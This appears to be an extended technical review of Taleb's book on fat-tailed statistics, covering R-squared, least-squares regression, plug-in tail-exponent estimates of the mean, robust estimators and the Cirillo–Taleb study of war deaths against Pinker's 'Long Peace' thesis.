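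When correlations change over time, the joint distribution of returns is no longer elliptical. Suppose two assets each have Gaussian returns with the same variance, and the correlation between them switches at random between 0.9 and −0.9, averaging zero. The variance of an equal mix of the two is then 19 times as high in one state as in the other. Overall, the mix has a kurtosis of 5.4, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, so it has fatter tails than either asset. An analyst who relied on the average correlation would wrongly expect the mix to be Gaussian and well diversified. Taleb argues that real returns aren't elliptical by any conceivable measure, and cites work by Rémy Chicheportiche and Bouchaud in support.

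Taleb's simulation of principal components is less convincing. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of variables that account for the most variance. Taleb generated 30 unrelated variables, for which all the components should be equally important. With 100 Gaussian observations, some components seemed to matter much more than others, but with 1,000 the differences mostly disappeared. When he used a stable distribution with exponent 3/2 instead, the differences remained.

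Unequal variances explain this better than spurious correlation, which is Taleb's explanation. Each variable's sample variance depends mainly on its own largest value, so the 30 sample variances never become equal, however much data one collects. The correlations between independent variables of this kind go to zero at a rate of roughly n^(−1/α), faster than for Gaussian variables. If the analyst first divided each variable by its sample standard deviation, the differences would fade as the data accumulated. The more serious danger is that extremes arrive together, as in the example with the pair at 20 and often in a market crash.

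### R-squared, and the dispute over IQ

A linear regression fits a line Y = aX + b + ε, where ε is the error. R-squared is the share of the variance of Y that the line accounts for. If X is a standard Gaussian, aX has variance a², so in a large sample

R² = a² / (a² + E(ε²)).

As the variance of the error grows, R² falls to zero, even though the slope a stays the same.

For errors that follow a Student T with scale σ and exponent α, E(ε²) is ασ²/(α − 2). The book's formula here has a stray factor of 2 in front of a² in the denominator, because Taleb subtracts a, rather than Y's mean, from Y. With a = 1, σ = 1 and α = 3, it gives 1/5 instead of 1/4, and it gives 1/2 for a perfect fit. Both the book's formula and the corrected one go to zero as α falls to 2.

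Small samples hide this decline because most contain too few of the rare, very large errors. With a = 1, σ = 1 and an exponent of 2, the true R² is zero, but a typical sample of 100 gives a value between 0.15 and 0.2. Taleb shows a sample with Cauchy errors (a Student T with exponent 1) in which R² is 0.985.

He uses the argument against studies that relate IQ to income and wealth, where he says R² is often "downright fraudulent". His example is the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, whose income figures are cut off at the extremes. This lowers the variance of the error and raises R². The mean squared error of the regression is 1.24 billion in the sample. Taleb fits a power law to the squared errors to allow for extremes missing from the data, and gets 2.2 billion. He writes that this makes R² virtually zero.

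The arithmetic doesn't support that. Multiplying the error variance by 1.77 can't reduce R² by more than that factor. A sample R² of 0.10, for example, would fall to about 0.06. Taleb's own estimate of the mean squared error, 2.2 billion, is also finite, which implies that the true R² isn't zero.

A low R² also doesn't show that two variables are unrelated. With a true R² of 0.06 and 5,000 people, the estimated slope would be about 18 standard errors from zero. IQ would then predict any one person's income poorly but still clearly predict average differences between groups. Researchers often avoid the tail problem by using the logarithm of income, since the logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential tail and finite moments of every order. But a model that predicts log income well may still predict average income in dollars poorly, because that average depends on the tail.

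Taleb's general rule that R² should be zero when the variance is infinite holds only if the error has a fatter tail than the explanatory variable. *A Note on the Coefficient of Determination in Models with Infinite Variance*, by Kurz-Kim and Loretan, works out the other cases for stable distributions. If the explanatory variable has the fatter tail, R² goes to 1. If both have the same tail exponent, below 2, R² remains random however large the sample. Their formula gives a median R² of 0.5 when the exponent is 3/2 and the error and the explained part have equal scales. But R² falls between 0.4 and 0.6 only 30 percent of the time, and below 0.1 or above 0.9 about 13 percent of the time. An analyst with such data could learn almost nothing from R², which is a stronger reason to distrust it than Taleb's.

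### Does least squares fail?

Least squares, the usual way to fit a regression line, minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Taleb writes that it "doesn't work" under fat tails because the Gauss-Markov theorem fails. He describes the theorem as requiring thin tails so that the line is unique.

Both parts of that description are wrong. The least-squares line is unique for any data set in which the values of X are not all the same, whatever the tails. The theorem requires uncorrelated errors with zero mean and the same finite variance, and a Student T with exponent 3 has finite variance. Under these conditions, least squares has the smallest variance of all linear unbiased estimators, meaning those that are weighted sums of the Y values and are right on average. Kurz-Kim, Rachev and Samorodnitsky (2005) point out in *Asymptotic distribution of linear unbiased estimators* that least squares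 remains unbiased even when the variance of the errors is infinite, as long as their mean is finite. In that case, it is no longer the minimum-variance choice.

The theorem's guarantee is modest, though, because a nonlinear estimator may do much better. The best-known alternative is least absolute deviations, which minimizes the sum of the absolute errors. When the errors follow a Student T with exponent 3, the theorem still holds, but least squares needs about 62 percent more data to be as precise as least absolute deviations in large samples.

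With infinite error variance, the gap between least squares and least absolute deviations widens as the sample grows. If the explanatory variable is well behaved and the errors are stable with exponent α, the least-squares slope converges as slowly as a sample mean of such errors, so at α = 3/2 halving its error takes 8 times the data. Hallin, Swan and colleagues (2012), in *One-Step R-Estimation in Linear Models with Stable Errors*, note that least absolute deviations keeps the ordinary rate of n^(−1/2) at every α, so halving its error takes only 4 times the data. They built an estimator that uses the ranks of the errors instead of their sizes, and one version of it beats least absolute deviations for every stable distribution with α between 1 and 2.

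None of this was news to econometricians. Hallin and colleagues trace the problem with least squares back to papers of 1966 and 1971. The later one, by Robert Blattberg and Thomas Sargent, derived the best linear estimator for stable errors with a known α between 1 and 2. For a line through the origin it is

a = Σ sign(x)·|x|^(1/(α−1))·y / Σ |x|^(α/(α−1)).

At α = 2, Blattberg and Sargent's formula is ordinary least squares. At α = 3/2, each y gets a weight proportional to x² instead of x, so the points furthest out count for more. If every x is the same, the weights are equal and the estimator is the sample mean. This fits Ibragimov's result that the sample mean remains the best linear unbiased estimator for tails that are not extremely heavy. The formula's weakness is that the analyst has to know α.

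Fat tails in the explanatory variable can help in estimating the slope, because they produce points far out on the horizontal axis, where an error of a given size tilts the line very little. Kurz-Kim and colleagues proved that if the errors have finite variance and the explanatory variable has an exponent αₓ of 1 or less, the error of the least-squares slope shrinks as n^(−1/αₓ). At αₓ = 1, doubling the data halves the error, which is far better than is possible with Gaussian data.

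Small samples show the same effect. *Linear Regression for Heavy Tails* (Balkema and Embrechts, 2018) compared estimators on a million simulated samples of 100 observations for each combination of tails. The explanatory variable had a Pareto distribution, and the errors had a Student t or Pareto distribution, scaled so that their middle half spanned one unit. Least squares performed well whenever the errors had finite variance. Least absolute deviations performed well when the explanatory variable had thin tails, and some new estimators did better when it had fat ones. For good estimators, the typical error in the estimated slope depended mainly on the tail of the explanatory variable, and was about 0.03 when the tail exponent was 2 and about 0.01 when it was 1.

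This accuracy depends on the relationship staying linear out to the extreme points. When one point largely determines the slope, a bend in the true curve or a recording error at that point can ruin the estimate, and the other 99 points can't reveal the problem.

Taleb's objection to least squares makes most sense for a trader hedging a position. Taleb draws two lines through the same data, an ordinary regression and a steeper one that allows for a large deviation not yet in the sample. The steeper line fits everyday movements worse, but hedging with it protects the trader against a move that could bankrupt them. Least absolute deviations would not help, because it gives large deviations even less influence than least squares does. The trader has to use a model of the tail to estimate how large the missing deviation could be.

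## What to use instead of the sample mean, and how statisticians received the book

When the sample mean converges too slowly to be usable, an analyst may still be able to estimate the shape of the tail. Taleb's main remedy is to estimate the tail exponent and then calculate the mean from it. He calls the result a plug-in estimate, or "shadow mean".

### From the exponent to the mean

Suppose the data follow a Pareto distribution with a known minimum L. The logarithm of X/L then has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. Exponential variables average out quickly, so a modest sample gives a fair estimate of 1/α. The maximum likelihood estimate of α, which is the value that makes the observed data most probable, is

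α̂ = n / Σ log(xᵢ/L),

and the plug-in mean is α̂L/(α̂ − 1). With L = 1 and the 80/20 exponent of 1.16, the true mean is 1.16/0.16, or 7.25.

Taking logarithms limits the influence of any one observation. In a typical sample of 100 from this distribution, the largest value is about 73. Multiplying that value by ten would raise the sample mean by 6.6. It would lower an estimated exponent of 1.16 only to 1.13, which would raise the plug-in mean from 7.25 to 8.7.

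The sample mean, by contrast, is usually below the true mean. For a Pareto, the share of observations below the true mean is 1 − ((α − 1)/α)^α, which gives the figure of 90 percent for the 80/20 rule. (The book gives 92 percent in one place and 98 percent in another, which would require exponents of about 1.12 and 1.02.) As the sample grows, the proportion of sample means below the true mean approaches 1/α, or 86 percent here. The median sample mean is only about 4.3 with 100 observations and 5.1 with 1,000.

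### The tail beyond the record

The shortfall comes from values larger than any in the sample. In a Pareto distribution, values above K contribute a share (K/L)^(1 − α) of the mean. (The book's formula for the part above K gives the part below it.) If K is the largest observation in the sample and α is 1.16, that share averages about 50 percent with 100 observations, 36 percent with 1,000, and 14 percent with a million.

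The probability that the next observation sets a record, on the other hand, depends only on the sample size, and is about 1 percent after a hundred observations. This is why Taleb says that the "empirical distribution", which gives each past observation equal weight and everything else zero, isn't empirical. Its probabilities converge well even with fat tails, but the mean multiplies each probability by the size of the outcome. An engineer who builds a levee to the height of the worst flood on record makes the same mistake of ruling out anything larger, since that flood must itself have exceeded an earlier record.

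### How accurate is the plug-in estimate?

The standard error of α̂ is about α/√n. With 100 observations and a true exponent of 1.16, that is 0.116. The formula for the mean divides by α̂ − 1, so even estimates within one standard error of the true exponent give plug-in means anywhere from 4.6 to 24. With 1,000 observations, the range narrows to between 6.1 and 9.1.

About 6 percent of samples of 100 would give an estimated exponent of 1 or less, which implies an infinite mean. Taleb therefore discards estimates at or below a cutoff slightly above 1. Estimates just above 1 are also a problem, because they produce enormous means. If the cutoff were exactly 1, the plug-in mean would have a power-law tail with an exponent of 1, which is fatter than the tail of the data.

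The plug-in estimate's typical error is a fairer test. With 100 observations, half of all plug-in estimates fall within about 2.7 of the true mean, which is hardly an improvement on the sample mean, where half of all estimates are too low by at least 2.9. With 1,000 observations the figures are about 1 and 2.1. The plug-in's relative advantage keeps growing with sample size, because its error shrinks as n^(−1/2) and the sample mean's only as n^(−0.14). By this measure, the sample mean needs a few hundred observations to match a plug-in estimate from 100, but several hundred thousand to match one from 1,000.

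The method works better for quantities that stay finite as α approaches 1. The Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1, equals 1/(2α − 1) for a Pareto distribution. With 100 observations and a true exponent of 1.16, moving the exponent one standard error either way gives a Gini of 0.64 to 0.92, around a true value of 0.76. Taleb, Cirillo and Fontanari calculate that at an exponent of 1.2 the ordinary Gini estimate can need 80 million observations to do as well as the plug-in with 100. That figure is too high, because one huge fortune raises both the numerator and the denominator of the Gini, and their formula leaves out the effect on the denominator. Including it multiplies the error by one minus the Gini, or 0.29, and reduces the requirement to about 44,000, which is still a strong argument for the plug-in.

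All of this assumes that the tail is Pareto. Suppose an analyst fits a Pareto to the upper half of lognormal data whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.2. In a large sample, the fitted exponent is 1.04 and the plug-in mean is 23.5 times the median, while the true mean of the upper half is 3.6 times the median. More data from the same range would not correct the error, though a plot might show that the tail bends.

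The usual precaution is to fit a power law only to observations above a high threshold, where many distributions look more like one, and to use an ordinary average for the rest. But a higher threshold leaves fewer observations to fit. If only the top 100 of 1,000 observations look Paretian, the estimated exponent is as uncertain as it would be with a sample of 100. The analyst has to balance a poor fit against a noisy estimate when choosing the threshold, and can seldom determine the best choice from the data.

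### Robust estimates of the mean

An analyst who doesn't want to assume a tail shape might use robust statistics, which seeks estimates that a few extreme values can't change much. Taleb objects that "robust statistics is not robust", because a measure that doesn't respond to a tail event may be uninformative and doesn't help with expected payoffs. This is a good objection to replacing the mean with the median or trimming the largest values. The median of the 80/20 Pareto, for example, is 1.8, a quarter of its mean.

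It is less convincing against newer methods designed to estimate the mean itself. The simplest is median-of-means: divide the data into k groups, average each group, and take the median of the averages. If the variance σ² is finite, Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson's survey of 2019 gives a suitable k for which the error is at most

σ · √(32 · log(1/δ) / n),

except with probability δ. For δ of one in a million, that is 21σ/√n. If the analyst knows only that the variance is finite, the best general guarantee for the sample mean is of the order of 1,000σ/√n. Olivier Catoni's estimator of 2012, which reduces the influence of large values smoothly, brings the figure down to about 5.4σ/√n in large samples, but needs a bound on the variance. These guarantees hold for finite n and for tails far fatter than the Gaussian's, which is what Taleb says statistics lacks.

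The advantage mostly disappears when the variance is infinite. Sébastien Bubeck, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi showed in 2013 that if the moment of order 1 + ε is finite, for ε up to 1, median-of-means has an error of order n^(−ε/(1 + ε)). No estimator can guarantee a faster rate for every distribution with such a moment. For a tail exponent of 1.16, ε must be below 0.16, so the guaranteed rate is no better than the sample mean's n^(−0.14), and halving the error takes about 150 times the data. The plug-in estimate converges faster only because it assumes a particular tail.

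Median-of-means can even make the shortfall worse. If 1,000 draws from the 80/20 Pareto are split into ten groups of 100, the median of each group's average is about 4.3, so the final estimate is typically close to 4.3 as well. The plain average of all 1,000 draws is typically 5.1. Taleb's objection therefore holds for the fattest tails, but he is wrong to apply it to every distribution with a finite variance.

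### Deaths in war

The book's main application of the plug-in method is a study, written with Cirillo, that covers armed conflicts over the past two thousand years. Death tolls in war seem to have a tail exponent below 1, which would imply an infinite mean. But no war can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb handle this in four steps.

They first multiply each toll by the ratio of the world's population in 2015 to its population at the time. They then remove the upper limit with the transformation

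φ(y) = L − H · log((H − y)/(H − L)),

where H is the 2015 population of 7.2 billion and L the smallest toll they count. This barely alters ordinary wars: a toll of 100 million becomes 100.7 million. But a toll of 3.6 billion becomes 5 billion, and one of 7.2 billion becomes infinite. Next they fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a power law with an adjustable scale, to the transformed tolls above 50,000, and get an exponent of 0.53 with a standard error of 0.04. Finally, they reverse the transformation and calculate the mean.

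| Smallest toll counted | Sample mean (millions) | Plug-in mean (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.1 | 31.1 | 3.43 |
| 25,000 | 9.8 | 36.2 | 3.69 |
| 50,000 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 3.67 |
| 100,000 | 13.4 | 47.4 | 3.53 |
| 200,000 | 16.6 | 63.1 | 3.79 |
| 500,000 | 24.8 | 82.6 | 3.31 |

Because the historical death tolls are unreliable, Cirillo and Taleb redraw them 100,000 times between historians' low and high estimates, and also remove 30 percent of the events at random. The tail exponent hardly changes. Other researchers have found similar values. According to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered this field, put the power-law exponent for wars at about 1.5. That figure describes the density, so it corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.5.

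The ratio of three to four is less certain than the exponent. With the scale held fixed, a change of one standard error in the exponent moves the first plug-in mean in the table from about 23 million to 48 million. The mean also depends on how the upper limit is treated. If Cirillo and Taleb simply cut off the fitted curve at the world's population, they get 18.8 million, only twice the sample mean. (According to an earlier chapter, a cutoff gives a higher mean than the smooth transformation, but here it gives a lower one.) Assigning all the probability beyond the limit to a war that kills everyone gives about 36 million.

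These differences are large because the estimate depends mainly on wars deadlier than almost any on record. In the fitted model, about three-quarters of the mean comes from conflicts that would kill more than a billion people, and each conflict has roughly a 1 in 150 chance of being that deadly. Taleb concedes that the fitted curve implies larger events than history contains. The study gives good reason to distrust the sample mean, but its support for any particular replacement is much weaker.

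### The dispute with Pinker

Cirillo and Taleb aimed the study at the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argues that violence has declined over the long run. One chapter covers the "Long Peace", the decline in wars among great powers and developed states since 1945. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a paper for a Nobel symposium, Cirillo and Taleb called the thesis statistically invalid. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb described the apparent drop after 1945 as the kind of optical illusion that follows any very large event.

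Much of the argument is about waiting times. In the book's unadjusted data, wars that kill more than 10 million people occur on average 102 years apart. If they occur at random at a constant rate, the probability of going 70 years without one is e^(−70/102), or about 50 percent. In the population-adjusted data, the average gap is 37 years and the probability is 15 percent. Neither probability is low enough to reject a constant rate. Taleb recommends waiting three times the average gap before announcing a change, since e^(−3) is about 5 percent. For wars on the scale of the two world wars, he puts that wait at 300 years.

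The book's figures cast some doubt on the constant rate. If wars arrived at a constant rate, the mean absolute deviation of the gaps between them would be 2/e, or 74 percent, of the average gap. The book's tables give 104 to 142 percent. Either these are mislabeled standard deviations, or large wars come in clusters. They clearly do in the unadjusted data, where every event with more than 20 million deaths falls within the last 150 years.

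In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker answered an earlier essay by Taleb, not the study with Cirillo. He wrote that the Long Peace was a fact about the past, not a forecast, and that he had said repeatedly in his book that a catastrophic war remains possible. He denied having claimed that the mean of war deaths had changed. He also pointed to evidence other than death tolls, such as the near disappearance of territorial conquest and the decline of conscription. He argued that wars can become less likely while the worst possible war becomes more destructive.

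Taleb considers it incoherent to say that violence has dropped but that the risk of extreme events may not have, because extreme events largely determine the mean. He is right about expected deaths. But analysts can test claims about how often great powers fight each other without estimating a mean, and a study of death tolls alone doesn't address the evidence on conquest or conscription. Failing to find a decline also doesn't show that there was none, because a record with so few large wars would rarely reveal a real decline. In a reply to the economist Michael Spagat, Taleb says only that the data don't support a structural change, but the study makes the stronger claim that the risk has not been decreasing. Spagat said in a talk at York that much of Pinker's book would stand even without the thesis about war.

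Later work has not settled the matter. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) sets out a direct test, which is to simulate wars from an unchanging process and see whether the post-war record looks unusual. Between 1940 and 2003 there were five large wars (those in the top quarter by battle deaths), or one every 12.8 years. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports that Aaron Clauset's 2018 study found no evidence for a long peace in such data. Its own analysis of wars from 1816 to 2007 finds a decline in their sizes only after dividing by world population. By contrast, *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* cites a 2018 study by Hjort in which 1965 was the most likely date for a change in war sizes, though that study allowed for only one change and assumed a particular form for the distribution. The result depends heavily on whether one measures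 the size of a war or a person's risk of dying in it.

### Reception

Taleb reports two complaints in the prologue. He says people who have just published an analysis based on variance often tell him there is "nothing new" about fat tails. And after a lecture in New York in 2018, a professor of mathematical finance told him that he showed what was wrong but offered few substitutes. Taleb answers that a pilot is better off with no instrument than with a faulty one, and that the book contains alternatives, though they take mathematical work.

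Both complaints are partly fair. Statisticians had bounds for finite samples, robust measures of spread and methods for fitting tail exponents long before Taleb, and the plug-in mean is ordinary parametric estimation. Kappa and the transformation for bounded tails are more original. The plug-in mean is a real substitute for the sample mean, but it helps most when the analyst has a large sample and good reason to believe the data follow a power law. An analyst with neither is left mainly with Taleb's other advice, to limit the possible loss or avoid the risk altogether.

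Academic statisticians seem to have written few formal reviews of the book. The better-known exchanges concern *The Black Swan*. *The American Statistician* published several responses to it and a reply by Taleb in 2007, and the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed it on his blog. Those responses can't be taken as judgments of the technical claims in this book, which appeared 13 years later.

The mathematician and investment writer Michael Edesess reviewed the book in Advisor Perspectives in August 2024 and called Taleb's view of fat tails and conventional statistics "without doubt correct". He gave his own example, a game of 40 coin tosses in which the average winnings are $69.67 but the average for 500 bettors could be anywhere from $21 to $237. He was more doubtful about Taleb's investment strategy of betting on crashes, which he considered almost impossible to test.

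Edesess also objected to the claim that a lognormal can behave like a thin-tailed or a fat-tailed distribution depending on its variance. He argued that a distribution either passes the mathematical test or it doesn't. Every lognormal passes the test for subexponential distributions, but Taleb's claim is about finite samples, where kappa varies greatly with the variance. On the traders' blog Daily Speculations, Zubin Al Genubi recommended the book in January 2024 but complained of poor editing and an abrasive tone.

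John Ioannidis and two coauthors argued in the *International Journal of Forecasting* that forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic had failed. Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied in the same journal that a single-number forecast of a fat-tailed variable gives policymakers little information, even if it turns out to be accurate. In the book, Taleb explains that such forecasts are fragile because deaths in an epidemic grow roughly as e^(rt), where r is the growth rate and t is time. An error of 1 in rt therefore changes the death toll by a factor of 2.7. If rt has an exponential distribution, the toll has a power-law tail.

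Taleb and Cirillo estimated a tail exponent below 1 for historical pandemics, and Taleb found much the same after repeatedly discarding half of the 60 largest at random. He concludes that governments should act early, while it is still cheap, without waiting for a reliable forecast. The exponent supports this as a general policy towards contagious diseases. It is less useful for judging a particular outbreak, because the data include only outbreaks that had already become large, so the exponent doesn't give the probability that a new one will.
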